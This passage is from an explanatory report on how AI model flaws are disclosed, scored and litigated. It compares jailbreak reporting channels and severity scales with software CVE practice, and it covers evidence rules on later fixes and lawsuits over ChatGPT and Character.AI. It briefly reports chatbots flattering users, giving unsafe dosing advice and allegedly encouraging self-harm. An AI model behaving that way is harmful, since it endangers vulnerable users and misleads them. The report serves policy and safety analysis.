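4. The company or the coordinator publishes an entry with an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. The entry describes the weakness and lists the affected versions. It usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

If the company does nothing, the researcher can publish anyway once the time is up, so the company can't bury the report.

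### Why an entry is not a confession

A CVE entry has no field for fault. The CVSS score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow, so an understandable mistake can score higher than a careless one. Many large software companies also write the entries for their own products.

The number of published flaws also makes disclosure seem less like an admission of fault. The CVE system gained more than 40,000 entries in 2025, and a large software company with none has probably not been looking for flaws. Programmers expect complex software to contain them, so they judge a company mostly by how quickly it fixes them.

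Publication also moves some of the responsibility onto customers. In 2017, hackers used a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package, to steal the records of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Apache had published a fix about two months earlier, but Equifax had not installed it. Regulators took action against Equifax, which agreed to pay at least $575 million.

The maker of vulnerable software can usually blame an attacker, and often a customer who didn't update. The provider in the dosing example can blame neither, because a parent asked an ordinary question and only the provider could have installed the fix.

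### Silent patching

Some companies fix a security flaw without mentioning it. They argue that announcing the flaw would show attackers where to look before customers have updated. This argument has some support. In December 2025, the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, announced a critical flaw and its fix, and within hours Amazon's security staff saw hacking groups linked to China trying to exploit the flaw.

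But attackers can find the flaw without the announcement by comparing the old and new versions of a program and working out what the change was for. In React's case anyone could read the code, so a silent fix would have hidden little. AI may also make such comparisons easier. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically, partly because attackers can sometimes build them from a public report or a patch.

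Silent fixes leave customers worse off than attackers, because few customers compare versions and many postpone updates that seem routine. On 28 October 2025 the security company Fortinet released a version of FortiWeb, its firewall for websites, that fixed a flaw through which attackers could create administrator accounts. It did not disclose the flaw until 14 November, by which time attackers had been using it for more than a month. The delay left customers without a reason to update quickly, and it did not hide the flaw from these attackers, who already knew how to exploit it.

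Both sides of this dispute assume that customers have to install the fix. Users of a hosted AI model don't, and outsiders can't compare its old and new weights, so keeping a fix quiet harms users less and reveals less to attackers. Providers can still publish these flaws. Since 2024, Microsoft has issued CVE entries for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install.

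### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, turns much of this custom into law for makers of software and connected devices, with duties that start on two dates.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to report it to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. It must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on the market, so a company in Fortinet's position could no longer lawfully stay silent about the attacks in the EU once it knew of them.

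From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also publicly disclose vulnerabilities they have fixed, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Once an update is available, they must describe the vulnerability, its severity and its effects, identify the affected product and explain what users should do. A manufacturer can delay publication if it reasonably believes the risks outweigh the benefits, but only until users have had a chance to install the update. It must release security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, which makes it harder to hide a fix in a list of improvements.

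The Act also addresses manufacturers' fear that reporting a flaw will count as admitting fault. Under Article 17, filing a required report does not by itself increase the manufacturer's liability. Like the FDA's disclaimer for device makers, this protects the act of reporting but does not stop an injured person from suing over the flaw.

The Act doesn't fit chatbots well. It covers remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, so it probably covers a phone app that relies on its maker's model but probably not a chatbot available only through a website. A vulnerability also counts as "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Nobody attacked the dosing assistant, so its provider wouldn't have to report an actively exploited vulnerability even at 6 unsafe doses in 1,000. A jailbreak comes closer to meeting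 the definition, although the person using it is often a customer with a valid account.

### Reporting a jailbreak

AI companies have adopted the private part of coordinated disclosure more readily than the public part. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes how members share vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with one another.

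Researchers outside the companies have fewer options, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent.

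Anthropic's newer channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is much closer to normal security practice. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened this channel after the government forced Fable 5 off the market.

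Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. The two authors suspect that fear of lawsuits is one cause of such silence, because a record of a known flaw could help a plaintiff prove negligence. That incentive is real, but a neglected inbox could also explain the silence.

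University researchers developed *FLARE-AI* (2026), a tool for routing reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. According to the accompanying paper, the CVE system includes some machine-learning flaws but has no precedent for many others.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Security teams use severity scores to decide what to fix first, but AI companies had no common equivalent for jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Anthropic published an early draft in July 2026, covering only cybersecurity. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

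| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

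Graders add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it afterwards, for example if a company has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw just before then, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model's behaviour would be identical. By contrast, Log4Shell itself still has a CVSS base score of 10.

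A jailbreak's score can fall to zero without any repair, so it is a poor measure of whether a safeguard was defective. The first criterion also favours Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic had matched the disputed jailbreak's results with weaker models, so the jailbreak would probably have been rated CJS-0, and the government's worry about worse variations would hardly have counted. Still, Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is helping to draft the scale, and the ban on lowering scores limits one form of abuse.

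A bigger problem is that the company usually grades the severity of flaws in its own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks. They propose that an independent body grade submissions, notify every affected company and publish statistics on how long fixes take. Software companies often grade their own flaws too, but outsiders can usually get a copy of the software and check.

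### Other scales

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the system's criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four.

0DIN, a bug bounty programme started by Mozilla, takes a different approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula for a score from 0 to 10:

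$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

$BV$ is the share of tested companies whose models are affected, and $BM$ is the share of tested models affected. $RT$ reflects how easily the technique transfers to other subjects, and $FD$ reflects how dangerous the output is. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that affects 4 of 5 companies and 6 of 10 models, with an $RT$ of 0.5 and an $FD$ of 0.8, scores 6.8. According to Thal (2026), the score covers harms ranging from chemical and biological threats to copyright violations.

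The two approaches can rank the same jailbreak very differently. A jailbreak that works on every company's models earns 4 points from 0DIN for reach alone, but it could be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale if the models reveal nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. 0DIN's score is closer to measuring how badly the safeguards failed, while Anthropic's is closer to measuring how much the failure matters.

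### Where the comparison with software fails

Programmers can usually find the lines of code that cause a software flaw, replace them and list the versions that contained them. A model's bad behaviour has no such lines, and a published entry often couldn't name the affected version either. Google gives a related reason for excluding jailbreaks from its programme, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, since a company can quickly block a class of requests without removing the model's ability to answer them.

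Fixes to models also tend to be partial. Even the classifier that Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back on the market doesn't stop the reported technique every time. Software patches fail too, but a CVE entry can normally identify a version that is safe from a given flaw. An accurate entry for a model would have to give the rate at which the flaw could be exploited before and after the fix.

Describing a jailbreak can also help people repeat it, and this danger lasts longer than it does for software flaws. A description of a software flaw is of little use against customers who have installed the patch, but a jailbreak may still work some of the time after a fix, or work on another company's model. For this reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test of how well models resist jailbreaks, omits its exact prompts and code and reserves the evidence for authorised auditors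 and trusted researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers could similarly discuss their findings at a high level after a fix while keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

None of this justifies keeping ordinary errors secret. Telling parents that an assistant recommended unsafe doses between two dates doesn't help attackers, and it gives parents a reason to check the advice they received.

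A CVE entry can avoid the question of fault because it describes a weakness without comparing the product with what its maker promised. In variant B, the provider could do much the same by reporting that a new filter had halved the published rate of unsafe doses. This would be harder in the main example, because the entry would have to include the rise to 6 in 1,000, which any reader could compare with the published rate.

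## Whether a later fix can be used in court as proof of a defect

A provider that reported the rise to 6 in 1,000 would give useful evidence to any family that sued. Its lawyers would also worry about the filter, because jurors who hear about a fix may assume the model was defective. American judges often keep evidence of a fix from the jury, but how much they exclude depends on the court, the legal theory and whether the patch came before or after the injury.

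### Rule 407

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers subsequent remedial measures, which are steps taken after an injury that would have made it less likely. A plaintiff can't use such a step to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. According to a treatise section, *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, the rule covers safety devices, new company rules, changed warnings, redesigned products and the firing of employees, as well as repairs. A new line in a system prompt or a retrained classifier would almost certainly qualify if it would have made the plaintiff's injury less likely.

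The drafters conceded that a repair's weakness as evidence would not alone justify the rule, because a jury could still reasonably infer a defect from the repair. They gave more weight to not discouraging safety improvements.

The original 1975 text of Federal Rule of Evidence 407 mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct, so federal courts disagreed about whether it covered strict liability for defective products. In 1997 the drafters added product defects and missing warnings, adopting the view that most federal appeals courts already held.

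A plaintiff can still use a fix for other purposes. One is impeachment, which means undermining a witness's testimony. If an engineer testifies that the old assistant was as safe as anyone could make it, the plaintiff's lawyer may be able to ask why the company changed it. A plaintiff can also use a fix to prove that a precaution was feasible, or that the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm, but only if the defendant disputes the point. In a 1961 case about a plane crash, the plaintiff used Boeing's later redesign of an alternator shaft to show that a safer design was feasible. In a 1964 case, a road contractor's later warning signs were evidence that the contractor controlled that stretch of road.

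A defendant can keep the fix out of evidence by conceding the disputed point. An AI company would usually concede feasibility, since its ability to add a sentence to a prompt would be hard to deny. Control is harder to concede if one company supplies the model and another builds the app, because each may blame the other for a bad answer. A patch by either company suggests that company could have prevented the answer.

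### California and Hawaii

California's rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, still covers only negligence and culpable conduct. In 1974, the Supreme Court of California held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* that the rule does not apply to strict liability.

Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout off-road vehicle when it fell 500 feet into a canyon in 1964. He blamed its aluminium gear box, which he said had broken from metal fatigue. The manufacturer said it had broken on impact. Three years after the accident, the manufacturer switched to malleable iron, and the trial judge let the jury hear about the change. The jury awarded Ault $700,000.

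The state's high court upheld the award. It reasoned that the section doesn't cover strict liability cases because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove "culpable conduct". It also rejected the worry about discouraging repairs, writing that a company that makes tens of thousands of vehicles would not give up an improvement and risk "innumerable additional lawsuits" just to keep evidence out of one trial.

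Justice Clark, dissenting, argued that selling a defective product breaches a legal duty and is therefore culpable. He also pointed out that companies change products because of cost, looks and efficiency, and that carmakers make hundreds of changes to each year's model. Jurors who hear about only one of those changes may treat it as an admission that the product was defective.

Both arguments are stronger for hosted AI. A provider that delayed a fix to protect itself in one lawsuit would leave the fault in place for every user, so the court's argument about incentives seems right. But a provider that changes its models every few weeks gives jurors many more chances to read too much into a single change, which was Clark's worry. The EU's new product liability directive addresses that worry by providing that a better later version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

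California courts later extended *Ault*. In 1984 the state's high court allowed evidence of warnings that a manufacturer had added after an accident. In *Magnante v. Pettibone-Wood Manufacturing Co* (1986), the California Court of Appeal allowed evidence of a fix by someone the plaintiff hadn't sued. After a boom came off a truck and hit a construction worker, his employer added a gate, a pin and safety chains. The court said it would have admitted this evidence even without *Ault*, because using a fix as evidence against someone else doesn't discourage the person making it. By the same reasoning, if a pharmacy app added its own filter after an injury, the injured person could use the filter as evidence against the company that supplied the model.

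Hawaii put the same exception into its rule, which lists "proving dangerous defect in products liability cases" among the permitted uses of a fix. The official commentary, reprinted in LegalFix's *Subsequent remedial measures*, says this codifies *Ault*. Colorado's high court also admits evidence of later fixes in design defect cases, according to *Applicability of C.r.e. 407 in Federal Court*. Many other states agree with *Ault*, according to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, which also summarises the criticisms. Critics object that the court had large manufacturers in mind, while a small one might not survive a single lost lawsuit, and that a company that has to pay damages will fear the evidence equally under either theory.

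The choice of court can therefore decide what the jury hears. Federal judges generally apply the federal rules of evidence even when state law governs the claim, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained in its *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine* in a 2025 case against Tesla. A Californian with a strict liability claim could use a patch to prove a defect in state court but not in federal court. A defendant sued in its home state's courts often can't move the case to federal court just because the plaintiff lives elsewhere, so San Francisco companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have more reason than most to worry about *Ault*.

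*Ault* helps only plaintiffs who can bring a strict liability claim, and it isn't settled that software counts as a product for that purpose. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google's YouTube to pay $6 million to a woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child. The jury found the companies negligent, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), and section 1151 bars using a later fix to prove negligence. The Daily Journal's *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the same judge heard arguments on whether another plaintiff could treat the platforms as defective products. The answer also matters to plaintiffs in the pending chatbot suits.

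### Patches that come before an injury

Rule 407 covers only fixes made after the injury being sued over. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice injures user 1 on 1 March. The company ships patch 1 on 10 March, the chatbot injures user 2 in the same way on 20 March, and the company ships patch 2 on 1 April. Either patch would have made both injuries less likely. Both users sue and want to use the patches to prove a defect.

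| | Patch 1, 10 March | Patch 2, 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| User 1, injured 1 March, in federal court | Barred | Barred |
| User 2, injured 20 March, in federal court | Not barred by Rule 407 | Barred |
| Either user, strict liability claim in a California court | Not barred by section 1151 | Not barred by section 1151 |

User 2 can use patch 1 as evidence of a defect because the company shipped it before user 2's injury. The drafters confirmed in a 1997 note that the rule covers only changes made after the event that harmed the plaintiff. The current wording, from 2011, is less clear. It covers measures that would have made "an earlier injury" less likely, and patch 1 would have made user 1's injury less likely. But the drafters described the 2011 changes as purely stylistic, so the 1997 limit should still apply.

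Patch 1 doesn't prove as much for user 2 as it would for user 1. User 1's chatbot lacked the patch, so the patch looks like a reasonable alternative design that the company should have adopted earlier. User 2's chatbot already had the patch, but user 2 can still argue that the company knew about the danger by 10 March and fixed it badly. The judge can still exclude evidence of the patch if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof.

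A later fix would be strongest as evidence of a defect if an old version injured someone after the company had fixed the new one. This can easily happen with AI models because a developer may keep using an old snapshot for months. It can also happen when a company updates a model in one product and leaves the old version running in another, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Frequent updates weaken the protection of Rule 407 because it excludes only fixes made after the injury. If a company releases a safety patch every two weeks, the rule would not stop a person injured at the end of December from using any of that year's roughly 25 patches as evidence. Jurors could hear about repeated attempts to fix the same behaviour and might conclude that the company knew it had a serious problem. That gives companies one more reason to keep their descriptions of patches vague.

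### Published postmortems

A postmortem usually explains what went wrong and what the company did about it. Courts generally don't treat reviews and studies done after an accident as remedial measures, so Rule 407 probably keeps out only the part about the fix. A plaintiff can generally use the rest against the company as its own statement.

In 2019 a federal judge in Florida admitted an audit report that the medical device company Zoll had commissioned after a patient's injury. The judge found that Zoll had hired the auditor to address what it saw as a communication problem with the FDA, not to correct the alleged defect. Bexis (2022), who blogs from the defence side of drug and device litigation, thought the judge should have excluded the report. In an earlier case about an air crash in Bali, a federal appeals court held that a report dated one day after the crash was not a remedial measure.

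Applied to AI companies, this would let plaintiffs use some parts of many postmortems to prove a defect, but not others. A person who blamed the flattering version of GPT-4o for an injury in April 2025 could probably use OpenAI's account of its testers' doubts, but in federal court could not use the company's return to the previous version to prove a defect. The testers' doubts are also much more damaging, because they show what the company knew before launch.

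The rule therefore gives companies much more protection for fixing a fault than for explaining it. Texas is harsher still, because *Rule 407* of the Texas Rules of Evidence makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove the defect. A carmaker's recall letter fits that description closely, since it has to concede a defect. An email telling paying subscribers that an assistant recommended unsafe doses might fit it too, if a court regards the assistant as a product.

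### Fixes that a government ordered

Some courts have held that Rule 407 covers only voluntary measures, because a company that has to make a fix can't be discouraged from making it. In 2015 a federal appeals court disagreed in a case against the drug maker Ortho-McNeil-Janssen. It refused to consider a later change to a drug's label as evidence that the earlier warning was inadequate, even though the FDA had ordered the change. Bexis agrees with the 2015 ruling because the rule's text makes no exception for government orders, and calls a contrary 2010 decision an anomaly.

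Another problem with excluding only voluntary fixes is that it lets in fixes a regulator forced, which are weaker evidence of what the company believed. The distinction would also be hard to apply to AI and vehicle software, where companies often act under pressure but without a formal order. Tesla, for example, agreed to its 2023 recalls while disputing NHTSA's analysis, and a court would have to decide whether that was voluntary.

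The Autopilot recall came up in a suit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs referred to the recall report in their amended complaint, and Tesla asked the judge to strike it. The judge refused in the *Order Denying Motion to Strike* (2024), while acknowledging having called the report a likely subsequent remedial measure. The court had not ruled on whether the plaintiffs could use the report to seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, not just compensate a victim.

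### Updates made for other reasons

Companies make many patches for unrelated reasons that would have prevented an injury. A company might retrain a model to make it better at mathematics and find that it also gives safer medical advice. Courts disagree about whether Rule 407 covers such patches.

Denise Chlopek wore a cooling device continuously for several weeks after toe surgery and lost nearly all of the toe. The manufacturer later added a warning against continuous use. Chlopek argued that Rule 407 didn't apply because the company hadn't changed the label for safety reasons. In 2007 a federal appeals court called the company's motive irrelevant, since the warning would have made her injury less likely. Her argument also conflicted with what she wanted the jury to conclude, which was that the company added the warning because the device was unsafe without it.

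In 2021 a federal judge in Ohio reached the opposite conclusion in a hernia mesh case. The manufacturer had responded to an FDA audit and begun a study because of a new European regulation, so neither step was a reaction to the injury to the plaintiff, Steven Johns. The judge held that Rule 407 covers only measures prompted by the injury. Otherwise, a company could invoke it for a change made ten years later.

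McQuillan (2022), a law professor, argues for the Ohio approach in *Limiting Limited Liability*. She thinks a later date alone should not be enough to exclude evidence, because there is no reason for a rule meant to encourage safety to protect changes unrelated to the harm. She also worries that parties will choose whichever court reads the rule in their favor. Judges could still exclude irrelevant or prejudicial evidence under other rules. The Ohio judge excluded the audit responses on those grounds, but admitted the study to show that the manufacturer could have run long-term tests before Johns's surgery.

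Bexis replies that the rule doesn't mention motive, and lists high courts in Arizona, Tennessee, South Carolina and Iowa that agree. He also argues that the drafters removed the rule's last reference to causation in 2011. That argument is weak because the deleted words were about an event causing an injury, not an injury causing a repair. A better reason to ignore motive, given in an older appeals court decision about a small aircraft, is that courts usually don't know why a company made a change. Yet the same court held in 2006 that the rule doesn't bar evidence of changes made merely to improve a product.

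Motive would be especially hard to establish for AI models, because a single update may combine dozens of changes and the company holds the records. Still, one advantage of McQuillan's approach is that a company that called its patch a routine improvement could not easily tell a judge that an injury had prompted it, so it might lose the rule's protection. Under the *Chlopek* approach, the company could call the patch an "improvement" in public and still describe it as a remedial measure in court.

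If user 2's injury had prompted patch 2, then under McQuillan's approach user 1 could use the patch as evidence. Hawaii's courts drew a related line in 2007, holding that a measure is not remedial if the company had decided on it before the injury. A provider with a fixed release schedule could therefore lose protection for a patch that was already in testing when someone was hurt.

### What jurors do with a fix

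Rule 407 is based on the assumption that jurors would give too much weight to a later repair. Chao and Santos (2019), in *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, tested this on more than 1,700 mock jurors, who each watched videos of one of two invented cases and gave a verdict.

In the first case, a tenant fell down a steep staircase and sued her landlord for negligence. In one version, the landlord argued that a safer staircase wasn't feasible. Another version added evidence that the landlord had later built a landing. In two more, the judge also told jurors to use that evidence for one purpose and not another, either without explaining why or explaining that the law is meant to encourage repairs. In the second case, an injured snowboarder sued the manufacturer over the board's design. It had similar versions, in which the manufacturer later made a safer board.

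Evidence of the fix helped the plaintiff win more often in both cases, especially the staircase case. For the staircase, the judge's instruction with a reason reduced findings of liability but did not cancel the effect of the evidence, and the plain instruction had no statistically significant effect. For the snowboard, the plain instruction appeared to do nothing, and the apparent benefit of the one with a reason could have been due to chance. If a court tried user 1's and user 2's cases together and told jurors to consider patch 1 for only one of them, the patch might therefore still influence their decision in the other.

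Chao reports in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* that evidence of the safer snowboard, surprisingly, lowered average damages from $310,000 to $259,000 and raised the share of blame that jurors put on the snowboarder from 31% to 46%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but together they significantly reduced what a winning plaintiff would receive (p = 0.04). Multiplying average damages by the average share of blame not put on the snowboarder gives a drop from about $214,000 to about $140,000. Because the plaintiff won more often but received less, the overall value of the case did not change significantly.

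Chao suspects that fixing the board made the manufacturer seem less blameworthy. That is plausible, but the effect appeared in only one of the two experiments, so the result needs to be replicated. The jurors were also online recruits who watched a video of about 16 minutes. If Chao is right, a company that patched its chatbot quickly and told its users might get some credit from a jury, probably more than one that updated it silently.

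### The dosing example in court

In the main dosing example, the provider shipped the prompt line and the filter after the family's injury, so in federal court the family could not use them to prove a defect. It could probably use the measurement of 6 in 1,000, because a measurement is not a repair, and it could also use the patch if the provider denied that a filter had been feasible. In a California court with a strict liability claim, section 1151 would not exclude the patch or the measurement. In variant B, the provider added the filter before anyone had reported an injury. If a family later reported an unsafe dose from before the patch, a federal court that followed *Chlopek* would exclude the filter as proof of a defect, while one that followed the Ohio judge might admit it, because no known injury had prompted the filter. In either version, a child harmed after the patch would be in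 user 2's position. The child's family could tell the jury about the filter, but the provider could answer that the filter was already running.

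## Lawsuits over chatbots and over quiet software changes

In a California court, a family can use a later patch to prove that a chatbot was defective only if the family is suing under strict liability, which covers products. OpenAI faces dozens of injury suits in California, and its filings there describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

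### Product or service

Strict liability applies to makers of defective products, such as a faulty ladder, but usually not to people who provide services, such as an accountant who gives bad advice. Courts have typically treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes it as unclear whether they will extend strict liability to chatbots.

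The best-known ruling for plaintiffs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. The company argued that product liability law doesn't apply to "a service like C.AI or to intangible content and ideas", as quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the strict liability claims proceed. She held that the app was a product where the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

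Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She later refused to let the company appeal early, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Conway's distinction suits claims about patches fairly well. An instruction never to end a conversation is part of an app's design, and the company's staff wrote it. But it can only hurt someone through the sentences the chatbot produces, so a company can always argue that the complaint is about expression.

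California judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms, the closest comparison to chatbots, are products. In 2023 one state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge decided to examine each challenged feature separately. The state court handling California's coordinated social media cases ruled that the platforms are not products but let negligence claims go ahead. If the ChatGPT cases go the same way, the families could still sue for negligence but could not use later fixes to prove it.

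### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve California suits into the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the move, and two plaintiffs opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also stayed the cases until a new judge took over. The stay halted challenges to the complaints, which would have been OpenAI's first chance to ask a judge to rule that ChatGPT is not a product.

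Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. On 24 July the plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In early August Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Those rulings settled how to run the litigation but not whether ChatGPT is a product or was defective.

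Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of talking to ChatGPT. Her estate is suing OpenAI in state court, and his is suing in federal court. On 13 April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt or dismiss the federal case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He doubted that the state case would resolve it, since encouraging a man's suicide and encouraging him to kill someone else raise different questions. Both estates make strict liability claims, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) notes. If OpenAI fixed something after the deaths, the state jury in the mother's case might therefore hear about the fix as proof of a defect while the federal jury in the son's case did not.

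In another federal case, a widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, and sold something harmful. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice.

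Whether a chatbot counts as a product matters much less to these states, because a company can mislead people about a service too. Their claims concern how OpenAI said its chatbot would perform, and a patch could help them by showing that the company knew its promise was untrue. The suits are only weeks old, so OpenAI has not yet answered in detail and no court has ruled on the claims.

### When the update is the alleged defect

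Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of the California cases in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on 11 April that year after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI twice weakened ChatGPT's rules for handling self-harm.

| Date | What the Raines emphasise | Other wording in the same rules |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT should refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" | The refusal covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
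| 8 May 2024 | ChatGPT "should not change or quit the conversation" | It should encourage users to seek support and give crisis resources |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm no longer appeared on the list of disallowed content | ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |

OpenAI made the May 2024 change five days before it launched GPT-4o, and the Raines allege that the company wanted to keep users engaged. They also allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April.

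The complaint has weak points. The Raines read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording was narrower. They also date the rule's removal to May 2024 in one place and to February 2025 in another. Adam's growing use could have resulted from the second change, but it could also have been a sign that he was getting worse.

A more serious problem is that both later changes appeared in the Model Spec, and publishing a new version doesn't change a model until the company trains or instructs it to follow that version. The Raines write that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT, and they will probably need the company's internal records to show what it changed in the deployed system and when.

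If they can show that, their theory has two advantages. The changes came before Adam's death, so even a federal court would not exclude them as later repairs. The theory also avoids a problem that National Law Review raises with design claims against AI, that nobody programs a model's specific answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that developers don't know exactly why a model chooses certain words over others, but people at OpenAI chose the wording of its rules.

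OpenAI's reported defence is mainly about causation. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, the company wrote that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. It also cited "misuse" and "unauthorized use" (LexisNexis, *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*). The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

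The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that ChatGPT followed its rules about offering help, but the Raines could answer that by continuing to talk, it also followed the instruction not to quit the conversation.

### Old versions and new safeguards as the safer design

A plaintiff can offer an earlier version as the reasonable alternative design they need, because the company has already built it. The Raines argue that safer alternatives were "both feasible and obvious", since ChatGPT had refused such requests for years. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, the parents of a teenager who died of an overdose make a similar argument. They say that earlier versions sometimes refused drug questions and that GPT-4o answered them more directly.

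An earlier version proves that a design was feasible, but it may not have been safer overall. A flat "I can't answer that" could leave a person in crisis without help. The Raines cite an open letter from clinicians who wanted ChatGPT to say that it isn't human and direct the user to a crisis line, which is a different design from the 2022 refusal. California law helps the Raines because once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

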